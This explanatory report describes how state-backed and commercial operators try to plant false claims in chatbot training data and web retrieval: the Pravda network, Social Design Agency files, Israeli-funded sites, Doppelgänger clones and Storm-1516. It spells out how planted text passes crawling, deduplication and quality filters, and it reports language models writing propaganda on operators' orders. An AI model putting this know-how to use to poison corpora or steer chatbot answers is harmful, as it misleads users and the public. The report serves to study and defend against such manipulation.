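# Planting false claims in AI training data by flooding the web and imitating trusted sources

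## How web text reaches a chatbot, and where planted text can enter

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from examples of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are language models with further training in conversation. They learn from billions of documents, mostly from the open web, where anyone can publish, and developers can't read all of them before training begins. A government, company or prankster who wants chatbots to repeat a false claim can try to get it into the training data by publishing it online.

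Planted text can reach a chatbot's answer in two ways. The model may learn it in training, months before anyone asks the question, or the chatbot may search the web after the question is asked and read the planted page before replying, a step called retrieval. Commentators often treat the two as the same problem, although they require different defences.

### From web page to training corpus

Before a model can learn from a new page on a small news site, the page has to enter a training corpus, the collection of text from which the model learns. First, a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, has to collect the page. Many developers rely on Common Crawl, a public archive that adds one crawl a month. Its November 2026 crawl holds 2.2 billion pages. Site owners can use a file named robots.txt to ask crawlers to keep out, but crawlers are free to ignore it. A publisher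 who wants machines to read the site posts a sitemap, a directory of its pages, so that a crawler can collect the whole site quickly.

Whether Common Crawl captures an article also depends on how the page is built. Common Crawl saves the HTML that a server sends but does not run JavaScript, which many modern sites use to load their articles. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of the archive by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes Chinese propaganda sites that Common Crawl had visited but saved without the article text. A crawler that loads each page in a real browser can capture such text.

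Most companies don't publish the details of the next steps, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute filtered 104 Common Crawl releases, which together held 252.6 billion documents. Software first extracted the readable text from the HTML. Simple rules then removed pages that came from blocklisted spam and adult sites, were very short or very long, were full of symbols or internal repetition, or contained stock spam phrases. A language classifier kept only English pages. These steps left 38.8 billion documents.

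The software then removed duplicates. It computed a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, for each document and kept one document per hash, which cut the pool to 12.8 billion. Another pass looked for near-copies, such as an article that appears on many domains under different headers, and kept only the version in each cluster with the latest crawl date, which may well be a copy rather than the original. A last pass cut long strings of text that recurred across the pool, after which 9.7 billion documents remained. This stage reduces ten thousand identical pages to one, which limits what an attacker can gain by posting the same text many times.

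Ettinger and colleagues then trained a small classifier to judge quality by distinguishing examples of good text (collections of instructions with answers, conversations with chatbots, plain-language explanations from Reddit) from a sample of ordinary web text. Its score therefore measures how closely a page resembles a helpful explanation, not whether the explanation is true. The team sorted the pool into 24 topics and 20 tiers of quality, then drew more heavily on the better tiers, repeating some of the best text. The web portion of the final mix held 3.15 billion documents, about one in eighty of the initial 252.6 billion. A distinct page had better odds of inclusion, because the initial figure counts a page again each time the crawler revisited it.

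Other open projects process web text in much the same way. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an English corpus built from 99 Common Crawl snapshots by extracting text, identifying its language, filtering it and removing duplicates. For European Portuguese, *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) reports that 3.4 billion documents from a national web archive remained after removing unwanted addresses, 1.7 billion after extracting text, 731 million after rule-based filtering and 148 million after the first removal of duplicates. So a page's presence in a public archive is weak evidence that any particular model learned from it.

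Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put this chain into a formula. They studied comments that an attacker leaves on other people's websites, but the reasoning carries over to any planted text:

P(included) = P(placed) × P(captured, given placed) × P(not filtered, given captured)

Because the terms are multiplied together, failure at any one stage makes the whole attempt fail. The attacker controls none of the stages directly, but can download the filters that open projects have released and test a text against them before publishing it. Graf and colleagues also point out that the filters judge whole documents and were designed to catch low-quality text rather than deliberate plants. A false sentence in an otherwise decent page may therefore get through because the rest of the page is good enough to pass.

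### From corpus to weights

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in the corpus. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual text slightly more likely. Each web page in the corpus changes the weights slightly, and the change usually grows if the same claim appears elsewhere. The model does not keep the page as a file or record its address.

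The Olmo 3 team pretrained the model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A shorter stage followed, using 100 billion tokens that combined the best pretraining text with exercises in mathematics, coding and question answering, so a page with a high quality score could be used twice. In post-training, the team turned the model into an assistant by training it on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and by reinforcement learning, in which software rewards outputs that pass a check.

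Later training can weaken the effect of text planted in pretraining data. DFRLab writes that once harmful content is in the weights, the only fix is a full and very expensive retraining, but that is too strong as a general rule. Graf and colleagues trained small models on corpora in which one token in a thousand came from planted text favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, the planted text raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points over a clean model. Only 2.6 points remained after ordinary post-training, which contained no planted text and was not meant to remove the preference. However, a brand preference in a small model is very different from a falsehood repeated in thousands of places in a commercial model's training data, and a preference that no longer shows in a model's answers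 may still be present in its weights.

### The retrieval route

Retrieval adds web text to the model's input without changing its weights. The chatbot turns the question into a web search and places text from the returned pages alongside the question. Which pages reach the model depends on search ranking, and a page can reach it without having passed any of the cleaning steps above.

OpenAI's documentation for site owners describes separate bots for training and retrieval. GPTBot gathers text for training, OAI-SearchBot supplies ChatGPT's search results, and ChatGPT-User opens a page when a user's request calls for it. A site owner can admit the search crawler and refuse the training crawler. If a site admits both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, so the same planted pages can supply training and retrieval.

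A company that discovers a propaganda site among its search results can block the domain, which removes the site from the next answer. Blocking doesn't change a model already trained on the site, so the company must train that model further or build a new one with a cleaner corpus. Retrieval can pick up a page within hours of publication, while a page in a training corpus has no effect until a developer trains and releases a model. That effect then persists even after the site goes offline.

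### Why an answer rarely shows its route

Readers can't tell from a false sentence whether the model learned it in training or just retrieved it from the web. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself in first place at a championship that does not exist. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. No company trains and releases a model that fast, so the page must have come through retrieval, even though the post's title refers to training data.

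Accounts of the audit that brought the subject to wide notice also confuse retrieval with training. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), of the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, 33 percent of the time. They described the network as infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data". The Alliance for Securing Democracy, summarizing the audit in *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, wrote that the material had moved into the "training data of major AI chatbots". The chatbots' answers alone could not have shown whether the claims came from retrieval or training. The Pravda sites also copy nearly everything from Russian state media and allied channels, so a model could have learned the same claims from the original outlets.

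Some checks help show whether a chatbot learned a false claim in training or retrieved it from the web. If the claim is newer than the model's training data, the model cannot have learned it there. If the chatbot repeats the claim with web search switched off, it is not retrieving it. A link in the answer shows that the chatbot retrieved the page, though the model may also have learned the claim in training. DFRLab used a more direct test on a base model, which has been through pretraining but not post-training. The researchers entered the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model continued it word for word. A close match on a long and distinctive passage is good evidence that the model learned it in training. The test needs a base model because post-training tends to hide such traces, and companies seldom release the base models behind their chatbots.

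### Poisoning, grooming and mimicry

Data poisoning means placing text in a training corpus to change how the trained model behaves. One form is a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger phrase. Another is a belief shift, which is a change in what the model asserts on a subject in ordinary use. Propagandists would mostly want a belief shift, since the people they hope to reach will never type a secret phrase. The well-known finding that 250 documents can compromise a model concerns backdoors, not belief shifts. For belief shifts, *Layer of Truth* (2025), a study of models whose developers keep updating them with fresh text, proposes that false statements need only appear often enough, without dominating the data. *Layer of Truth* calls this poisoning by repetition.

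The term "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model) comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops*, a report on the Pravda network that the American Sunlight Project, an American anti-disinformation group, published on 26 February 2025. The group's researchers noticed that the network's sites published enormous amounts of text but were barely usable by people. They inferred, without treating this as proven, that the likeliest audience was machines. They also suggested two other possible motives: to saturate the internet with pro-Russian material, and to make claims more believable to people by repeating them across many outlets. In a footnote, they acknowledged that outsiders do not know whether developers remove duplicated text. This matters because the network's pages often repeat each other verbatim, so removing duplicates could keep much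 of their text out of training data.

Usage has varied since. *LLM Grooming* (Danet, 2025) distinguishes grooming from classical data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a dataset that developers have curated. A groomer instead floods public sources and waits for developers to collect from them. Danet also counts material that reaches the model through retrieval. In this broad sense, LLM grooming means publishing in bulk so that language models will learn the text or retrieve it. It is also a form of data poisoning when the aim is to influence training, but "poisoning" is a loose description when the aim is only retrieval, because no corpus changes.

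Authority mimicry means giving a planted claim the outward signs of a credible source. *FVH-Bench* (2026), a safety test for image generators, uses the term for pictures such as a fake public-health notice with an official masthead, seal and signature. Planted text can do the same with a newspaper's page design, an institute's name, or a journal article's abstract and references.

Both strategies work best on topics that few other sources cover. Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, call a search term a "data void" when the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". They were writing about search engines, but a chatbot that searches the web has the same problem, and a training corpus can have similar gaps. The hot-dog championship was an extreme case, because the only page about it was deliberately false.

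### One claim, planted twice

Take an invented claim, that linden tea prevents kidney stones, and suppose that somebody wants chatbots to repeat it.

One plan relies on volume and puts the false claim on 10,000 cheap pages, such as recipe blogs, health tips and machine-written local news. No single page needs to be convincing. If the pages are copies, deduplication removes almost all of them, so the publisher has to reword each one, which a language model can do cheaply. Each page then has to pass the filters on its own. Those that pass expose the model to the same association repeatedly, and on the web they raise the odds that a search about linden tea returns at least one of them.

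The other plan is to forge five journal articles, with plausible authors, methods and tables of results. Duplicate removal would not filter out five distinct papers. They would also probably be collected separately from ordinary web pages. Ettinger and colleagues gathered academic PDFs with a separate crawler that started from academic sites and paper repositories, and those documents supplied 13.6 percent of the tokens in the Olmo 3 mix. The average academic document contributed about 9,600 tokens, compared with about 1,400 for a web page. The team checked the PDFs for language, spam keywords, duplicates and personal information, but describes no check that a journal exists. Even so, five papers will have no noticeable effect among the other 84 million academic documents unless the model gives a claim in a journal more weight than the same claim on a recipe blog. The forger also depends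 on that extra weight in retrieval, where the model reads the papers alongside whatever else the search returned.

Source trust, a model's tendency to accept a claim more readily from some sources than from others, can therefore protect a model or mislead it. It might lead a model to discount the 10,000 pages, which would easily mislead a model without it. But if that trust depends on appearances that anyone can forge, the model might still accept what the five papers claim.

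To judge how much of this is a real danger, we need to answer three questions. Does planted text get past cleaning into training corpora, and past ranking into search results? How much of it does it take to change a model's output? Does giving some sources more weight than others protect a model, or make it easier to manipulate?

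## Investigations of networks that publish for crawlers

Most of what outsiders know about bulk publishing for machines comes from the Pravda network, though the investigators who uncovered it were not thinking about language models. In 2023, VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, found a French-language site full of pro-Kremlin news. Its *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes how the agency linked that site to 192 others through shared server addresses, page code and a browser icon. VIGINUM named the whole set Portal Kombat. Later researchers mostly use "Pravda network" to mean the newest part of that set.

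### From town portals to fifteen million articles

The oldest 147 sites date from 2013 onwards and are named after Russian and Ukrainian towns. Much of their content is harmless local news about sport, festivals and public institutions. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the operators added 41 sites for Russian speakers in Ukrainian towns, including several under occupation. In June 2023 they launched five more, all named Pravda (Russian for "truth"), for readers in France, Germany, Poland, Spain and English-speaking countries.

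None of the sites carries original reporting. Software copies posts from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, translates them and publishes them around the clock. Nobody seems to check the results. In one French article, Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, appears as "The Column". The five Pravda sites published 152,464 articles in their first three months.

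The second part of VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) identifies TigerWeb, a small web company in Crimea, as the network's builder. Archived copies of the older sites carry TigerWeb's logo beside the Russian words for "development and technical support", and some also show an email address belonging to its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko. TigerWeb sells websites, maintenance and search promotion, and advertises on its own site its skill at getting pages to the top of Google or Yandex. VIGINUM suspected that the company was working for a client but could not identify one. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb and Shevchenko in July 2025.

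The best-known figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, comes from the American Sunlight Project. By early 2025 its researchers had counted 97 distinct sites, including editions for NATO, for President Macron and for speakers of Basque. They picked ten at random, counted what each published in 48 hours, and scaled the average of 213.4 articles up to 97 sites and a full year. A small arithmetic error (213.4 times 97 is about 20,700, not the printed 20,273) hardly affects the result. A bigger problem is that one sampled site, the Serbian-language edition, supplied 1,112 of the 2,134 articles. Without it, the same method gives about 2 million a year. The sample also missed the busiest sites. The United States edition alone published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together, so the researchers called their figure a likely underestimate.

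The Finnish company CheckFirst collects articles directly from the Pravda network's sites and publishes the totals on a public dashboard, which it launched with DFRLab. In April 2025, DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* put the total at 3.7 million articles. That figure is close to the American Sunlight Project's, but it covers nearly two years of publishing rather than one. *Pravda Network*, a page by the Georgian fact-checking outlet Myth Detector, gives the dashboard's total on 8 August 2025 as 5.1 million.

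In autumn 2026, CheckFirst searched the archives of every site again and recovered articles it had missed. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) reports a new total of 15,046,455 articles, published between June 2023 and 28 October 2026 on 88 sites and in 47 languages. Part of the increase from the previous total of 7 million comes from the recovered articles. By the new count, the network published about 3 million articles before 2025, 6.8 million in 2025 and 5.2 million in the first ten months of 2026. Its output has stopped growing, at roughly 18,600 articles a day in 2025 and 17,300 a day in 2026, but it continues to publish despite sanctions.

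DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) gives different counts, of more than 150 websites and over eighty languages. Redirects may explain some of the difference in the number of sites, since the American Sunlight Project found 182 domains and subdomains leading to its 97 sites. The number of separate stories must also be far below 15 million. The project found that the North Korean and Syrian editions had identical front pages.

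Very few people read the network's articles on the sites themselves. VIGINUM cites traffic estimates averaging 31,000 visits per Pravda site in November 2023; the French site had the fewest, at 10,700. A year later, according to the American Sunlight Project, the United States edition drew 955 visits in a month, averaging 29 seconds each. At the rate the researchers measured that January, the site was publishing about fifty articles for every visit. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. Its twelve working accounts on X all followed one another, and none had more than 57 followers.

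Site visits understate the network's reach because some people encounter its material without visiting a Pravda site. *Link by link: hundreds of webpages cite pro-Russia Pravda network*, by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, documents links from other websites. Wikipedia articles have also cited Pravda pages.

### The case for machines as the audience

The American Sunlight Project inferred that the Pravda sites were meant for machine readers because they served human readers so poorly. The sites had no search box, scrolling often failed, and pictures overlapped the text. A translation error turned BRICS, the group of emerging economies, into "BRIKS" across many pages. Russian propagandists can build an attractive site when they want readers, as they did for RT, the Russian state broadcaster. Yet the Pravda operators kept adding editions and gave most of the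 foreign-language ones an English version, so one English article could appear at dozens of addresses.

DFRLab later added evidence about crawlers, noting that the English-language site maintains a sitemap of its articles. It also made a stronger claim about the network's purpose than the American Sunlight Project had, writing that the network is "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of certain language models.

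John Mark Dougan, a pro-Kremlin propagandist and former Florida police officer who lives in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard quoted the remark in their account of the Pravda network. It is good evidence that people in Moscow were discussing the tactic, but weak evidence about TigerWeb, because Dougan is associated with a different set of sites, which researchers call CopyCop. The American Sunlight Project notes that Portal Kombat sites have republished CopyCop material, but they republish nearly anything that favours the Kremlin.

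### Other reasons to publish what few people read

Timing is the weakest part of the case. The American Sunlight Project dates the Pravda network to February 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and treats this as a sign that the network was meant to influence chatbots. That is when somebody registered the German domain, but the method was already in use in 2013. According to VIGINUM, Shevchenko registered 25 sites less than three minutes apart on 2 December 2013, and another 30 portals appeared within a few minutes on 29 November 2018. The first wartime sites, from April 2022, also came before ChatGPT. Nobody can have designed this kind of site with chatbots in mind, although chatbots may have been a reason to expand from five Pravda sites to nearly a hundred.

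Search ranking explains much of the original design. When VIGINUM searched Google for broad terms such as "France Ukraine", the French Pravda site did not appear among the first results. For the narrow query "leader palestine syndicate", it was the first result. Publishing thousands of pages on passing events is a sensible way to appear in rare searches, because few other pages match them. A reader who arrives from Google goes straight to an article and may never notice that the site has no search box. DFRLab also found tags in the page code that list each page's translations for search engines. Sitemaps help Google find the network's pages, as they do for Common Crawl.

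The low traffic casts doubt on this explanation. If the United States edition was meant to attract visitors from Google, it had failed by the end of 2024, yet the operators kept it going. They may still have been seeking that traffic. A site that ranks well for rare queries also appears when a chatbot searches the web, so the operators could have reached chatbots without planning to.

DFRLab's *Russia's so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) suggests another motive, describing the reposting and translation as an attempt to reach a wider audience and get around sanctions. RT, RIA Novosti and Lenta, three of the network's five main sources, are under EU broadcasting restrictions, and the Pravda sites make their articles available to European readers again. According to DFRLab, twenty Pravda sites spread a story in February 2026 that President Zelenskyy had told Belgium's prime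 minister in a call that the front was in a "catastrophic" state. The story came from the website of a Belgian radio station that mostly covers entertainment, and no other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported such a call. Most of the articles were in French or English, which is consistent with an effort to reach European readers. However, evading European sanctions would not explain an edition for Mali or North Korea.

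A contractor would have reason to open those editions to impress a paymaster, since each one adds a country to the list. An operator with working software and no particular reader in mind would also have reason to, since another edition costs almost nothing. The Basque edition had no news about the Basque Country when the American Sunlight Project looked at it, and the one for Guinea-Bissau published three articles in two days. But no contract, invoice or progress report from TigerWeb has become public, so the paymaster explanation rests on the same kind of inference as the language-model one.

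Several of the most quoted observations fit every explanation. Low readership is consistent with writing for crawlers, with a contractor who may never have to report readership, and with a search-promotion scheme that failed. Automation accounts for the high volume whatever the purpose. DFRLab found that publishing surged around elections and major news. These surges could be deliberate attempts to dominate the news cycle, or they could occur because software that copies news channels publishes more whenever those channels do.

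Other observations are more useful:

- **Copying word for word** counts against a skilled attempt on training data, since the removal of duplicates would defeat it. It counts for less if the operators did not know how developers clean a corpus, or cared only about retrieval.
- **Accounts on Telegram, X, VK and Bluesky** have little use for a network meant only for web crawlers. They suggest that the operators wanted human readers as well, or at least did not mind having them.
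- **The Syrian edition** went online shortly after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. A person must have made that decision, and it suggests an interest in current events, which favours search and retrieval over training that may take place a year later.

TigerWeb most likely built a cheap copying system to win search traffic, and whoever pays for it may since have come to value its effect on chatbots. This evidence does not justify DFRLab's "almost certainly". CheckFirst has become more cautious. In 2025, its *“Pravda” Network* said that the operation "aims (and succeeds) at polluting" language models. By November 2026, Nelly P. was also presenting the rival view, that chatbots cite such sites because niche topics lack credible sources, without choosing between the two.

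### Operators who wrote their aims down

Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show*, report for Bloomberg on 73 leaked files that document the plans of the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Moscow firm that works on Kremlin influence campaigns. The files date from May 2023 to April 2026. They describe news outlets, false think tanks and reference sites that imitate Wikipedia, meant to capture search traffic and influence chatbots. One proposal was to create an Armenian copy of Wikipedia, with Russia-friendly passages in its most-read pages, before Armenia's June 2026 election. Bloomberg found three Wikipedia-style sites for Armenia, which their hosting company had recently suspended.

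A planning document on Germany reports 200,000 finished web pages and sets monthly targets, including editing 100 articles for search engines and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms. The document is much better evidence of intent than anything known about TigerWeb, but it is poor evidence of achievement. Outsiders can't check the 200,000 pages because the document doesn't name the German sites, and a firm that wants to influence AI may still exaggerate its progress to a paying client. An outside contractor also can't train a commercial model on a monthly schedule, so the training target may refer to something simpler, such as pasting articles into chatbots, or it may exist mainly to fill a report to the client.

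The two Russian operations have overlapped, but too little to suggest much of a partnership. From October 2023, VIGINUM saw 304 automated X accounts from Doppelgänger, a campaign associated with the Social Design Agency, share six Pravda links.

Israel's government has paid for similar work more openly, because American law requires agents of foreign governments to register and file their materials. YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan* (2026) quotes a filing in which Clock Tower X, the company of former Trump campaign manager Brad Parscale, offers "GPT framing results on GPT conversations", which almost certainly refers to influencing ChatGPT's answers. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* calls Parscale's operation relatively transparent for foreign lobbying.

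A second American contractor, the advertising firm Piro, runs the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026), a small disclaimer on the site names the Israeli Government Advertising Agency as the client. YAC News counted 124 reports published by the institute in nine days. Gault (2026), in *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, found that every headline contained a question, much like one a user might ask a chatbot. A detection tool classified three sampled articles as entirely AI-written apart from their bibliographies.

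The site also has an llms.txt file, a plain guide to its contents for language models. Ordinary readers and traditional search rankings don't need one, so it points more specifically to language models than a sitemap does. Neither the American Sunlight Project nor DFRLab reports one on the Pravda sites. The operators were also watching chatbots. Hanover Institute's *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026), an article filed with the US Justice Department, compares ChatGPT's answers to 20 questions with the results of a Reddit search on the same questions. ChatGPT rejected the conspiracy theory every time, while the Reddit results supported it by about seven to one.

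Hanover's methods resemble the Pravda network's, but its articles cite real sources, and much of their content is argument rather than invention. Hanover's output of 124 reports is also tiny compared with the Pravda network's 18,000 articles a day.

Piro sells the same service to companies under the name "AI Story Optimization". Gault reports that the firm promises to map every source that models use, including Reddit threads, video transcripts and product reviews, and then strengthen a brand's story where it is weak. Novak (2026), in *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots*, explains that marketers call this generative engine optimization, by analogy with search engine optimization. Sellers advertise these services openly, so their commercial intent is clear. They mostly promise a place in the chatbot's answer, which suggests that they target retrieval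 rather than training. A company can also use the technique to promote accurate information.

Evidence of intent is weakest for Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms that spread state media under other names. DFRLab found Glassbridge's sites in Common Crawl, but without their text, so whoever built the pages probably did not design them for that crawler.

### How far an outside investigation can go

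Investigators can trace ownership through details such as TigerWeb's logo in an old footer or a server address that several sites share. They can measure output by collecting the articles, and can read the page code to see how the operators try to attract crawlers. All of this evidence is public, so other researchers can repeat the work. The client's identity and purpose are harder to establish. Bloomberg needed a leak to learn what the Social Design Agency wanted, and reporters learned what Israel was buying because its contractors had to file papers. No comparable leak or filing has appeared for TigerWeb.

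Investigators can't tell from an operator's files whether the work changed any model, because the operator seldom knows. YAC News reports that Perplexity, Copilot and ChatGPT have cited Hanover material, but this is evidence only that they retrieved it, not that they were trained on it. CheckFirst's count of 15 million articles measures how much was placed on the web, not how much crawlers captured or how much remained after filtering. Common Crawl had captured roughly 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025.

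## Cloned news sites, false institutes and forged papers

The Pravda sites rely on volume and do little to look trustworthy. Other operators publish far fewer pages and make each one look like it came from a newspaper, a research institute or an academic journal.

How well such a disguise works depends on who or what reads the page. A person sees the masthead and may glance at the address. A logo has little effect on a search engine's results, but the address and the sites that link to it matter a good deal. Text extraction removes logos and layout, and usually the address, but keeps bylines, institute names, references and journalistic style, so these can end up in a model's training data. A chatbot that searches the web will often receive the title and address as well. Most known disguises come from campaigns aimed at human readers, and only some would work on a machine.

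### Copies of real newspapers

Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign active since at least February 2022, is named after its copies of real websites. EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger Hub* (2022) lists Le Monde, The Guardian, Der Spiegel, Fox News and the Italian news agency Ansa among the outlets it copied. Qurium's *Under the hood of a Doppelgänger*, an early technical investigation, found that Germany was the main target, with copies of eight major German outlets. The operators also imitated the French foreign ministry, the German interior ministry and NATO, and announced made-up measures such as a tax to support Ukraine.

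Each copy used the newspaper's page design and a web address close to the real one. The copy of Le Parisien, for example, was at leparisien.ltd instead of leparisien.fr. Euronews (2023) reports that the operators added links to real articles on the newspapers' own sites, so a reader who clicked around to check would soon reach genuine journalism. French officials counted 49 fake articles about the war in Ukraine.

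The writing was often poor, so the deception depended mostly on the design, which text extraction removes. The copies also gained nothing from the newspapers' standing with search engines, which would treat leparisien.ltd as a new and unrelated site. The operators brought readers in by other means, including adverts from disposable Facebook pages and comments from fake profiles. They also hid pages by country, so a visitor in France could not open an article meant for Germans. This would also have blocked crawlers in the wrong country, so anyone who wanted the text in AI training data would have avoided it.

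Doppelgänger therefore looks like an operation aimed at people, and it had limited success even with them. Two of its servers recorded 828,842 clicks over 7,983 campaigns between May 2023 and July 2024, or about 100 per campaign, according to Bavarian intelligence data reproduced by EU DisinfoLab. DFRLab could not get a large Meta model to reproduce text from Doppelgänger's own news brand, Reliable Russian News, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. A copied newspaper page is more likely to mislead a chatbot that searches the web, provided it appears in the search results, because it may carry the name Le Parisien and an address that differs from the real one only in its ending.

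Copying a newspaper also gives the authorities a reason to act. In September 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it was seizing 32 Doppelgänger domains, partly for breaches of criminal trademark law. Other campaigns have imitated news outlets too. DW cites a NewsGuard count of 40 reliable media organisations that impostors have copied since 2018.

By late 2024, according to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), Doppelgänger's adverts on Facebook and Instagram showed a little text over an image and didn't link to any website. Some of the people behind the campaign now also use invented news brands, which don't infringe anyone's trademark. In the first half of 2026, Meta removed a separate campaign by the Social Design Agency, one of the two firms behind Doppelgänger, that promoted supposed local outlets such as "Pulse Media UA".

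### Newspapers that never existed

An invented newspaper has no reputation, so its operators have to fake one. Meta describes a Russian network that set up Facebook pages months before Hungary's 2026 election, filled some with legitimate news, and then renamed all the pages at once just before its campaign began. A pro-Ukrainian network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria built local news sites for ten countries, used language models to write original articles to surround its propaganda, and gave its invented journalists social media accounts.

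*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of what such sites publish. It examines Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that works largely through CopyCop, the network of sites associated with John Mark Dougan. The study compares 2,646 French articles that appeared on 84 of the operation's sites between December 2024 and December 2025 with 2,385 articles on similar subjects from the group that owns Ouest-France, a large French newspaper. Ouest-France has a stake in the matter because the operation has impersonated it, and some of the researchers work for its owner.

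The propaganda looks like news but quotes people far less often. In a software count, an average of 32 percent of the sentences in each real newspaper article contained a quotation, compared with 11 percent on the Storm-1516 sites. Quotation is a rough measure of sourcing, because a reporter can name a source without quoting it, but an earlier hand count cited by Icard and colleagues found a similar gap. Readers judged the sources adequate in 35 percent of propaganda articles from an older campaign and 80 percent of mainstream ones. The Storm-1516 articles also scored as vaguer, more opinionated and more negative, especially towards the end.

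One article went online with a checklist still in the text, left by the language model that wrote it, describing how it had followed ten instructions. They included rewriting an existing article in French, condemning Emmanuel Macron and Volodymyr Zelensky, speaking well of Vladimir Putin, and not mentioning other media. According to the checklist, the model followed the instruction about other media by removing references to the magazine Le Point and to Britannica, among others. The operators probably gave this instruction so that the article would pass as the site's own reporting.

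Icard and colleagues used another language model to search for similar slips and found them on 50 of the 84 sites. The slips included a claimed identity in 81 articles, typically that of an expert with more than 30 years' experience; comments on the writing model's instructions or source text in 115; and lapses into English in 42. These counts are approximate because nobody checked the search against human judgements. The comparison with Ouest-France also mixes several differences: machine against human authorship, propaganda against journalism, and 84 sites against 12. But the checklist shows that at least some of the differences were deliberate.

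These articles would be harder to filter out of training data than the Pravda network's copies. After the team set exact duplicates aside, nearly 10 percent of the Storm-1516 articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5 percent for the real newspapers. Software would not easily discard the other 90 percent or so as copies of each other. The missing quotations would not necessarily count against them either, since the Olmo 3 quality classifier has no separate test for sources.

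The operators probably generated the articles with models running on their own machines. Insikt Group, a threat-intelligence team, had named uncensored versions of Meta's downloadable Llama 3 models as the likely source. To test this, Icard and colleagues had seven models rewrite the articles and real journalism, on the theory that a model makes fewer changes to machine-written text than to human text. All three suspected Llama models changed the propaganda less than the journalism. Two Mistral models did too, one of them by the widest margin, so the test is better evidence that a model wrote the articles than of which one did. When operators use a downloaded model, no AI company can notice the misuse and close their account.

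It is less clear whether Storm-1516 wants to reach models. Dougan's remark about changing "worldwide AI" is stronger evidence of that aim here than it is for the Pravda network. But the leaked checklist doesn't mention chatbots, crawlers or search engines, and every instruction in it would make equal sense for a site meant only for French voters.

### Institutes with borrowed experts

An institute can give a claim more authority than a small newspaper can, with less text. The International Burke Institute calls itself an "expert community" based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely in Russia, that wrote social media posts to promote the institute. The operators told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic sign that they were Russian. ChatGPT did not write the articles on the institute's website, one of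 which mentions a "Svetofor coalition" in German politics. *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", and Germans call the coalition the *Ampel*, the German word for the same thing.

To appear credible, the website listed real scholars as its experts, including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. Brandt writes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that it also named at least three current or former experts from her own organisation, the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being a partner of the institute. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, with some attributed to the wrong person. For example, a study of migration policy appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. She shares a first name with one of the study's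 real authors, so this may have been a mistake.

The institute has denied wrongdoing, and in a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post it "strongly rejects" a Le Monde article based on OpenAI's findings. Brandt notes that the statement does not address UNICEF's denial. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

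The copied articles would score well on a quality filter because they are genuine research. Duplicate removal might even keep the copies and discard the originals, since a rule like Olmo 3's keeps the latest near-copy. But the model would learn only what the original articles contain, and this would not help the operators unless the model also learned to associate the institute's name with sound work.

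The institute's "sovereignty index" is a more direct risk. It supposedly measures how independent each country is, and the operators used it to praise Russia and criticise Western governments. Nobody else publishes these scores, so the operators have in effect created their own data void, and a chatbot that searches for the scores would find mainly the institute and its promoters. Meta describes a similar use of numbers in Moldova, where a fictitious research institute ran opinion polls with leading questions and its operators advertised the answers as statistics. Text extraction preserves the percentages but may lose the wording of the questions.

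Even specialists can misjudge such claims. In 2024, OpenAI gave another operation a higher impact rating, largely because the operation seemed to have information partnerships with British websites. Later research by VIGINUM and others found that the partnerships were probably fictional (OpenAI, 2025).

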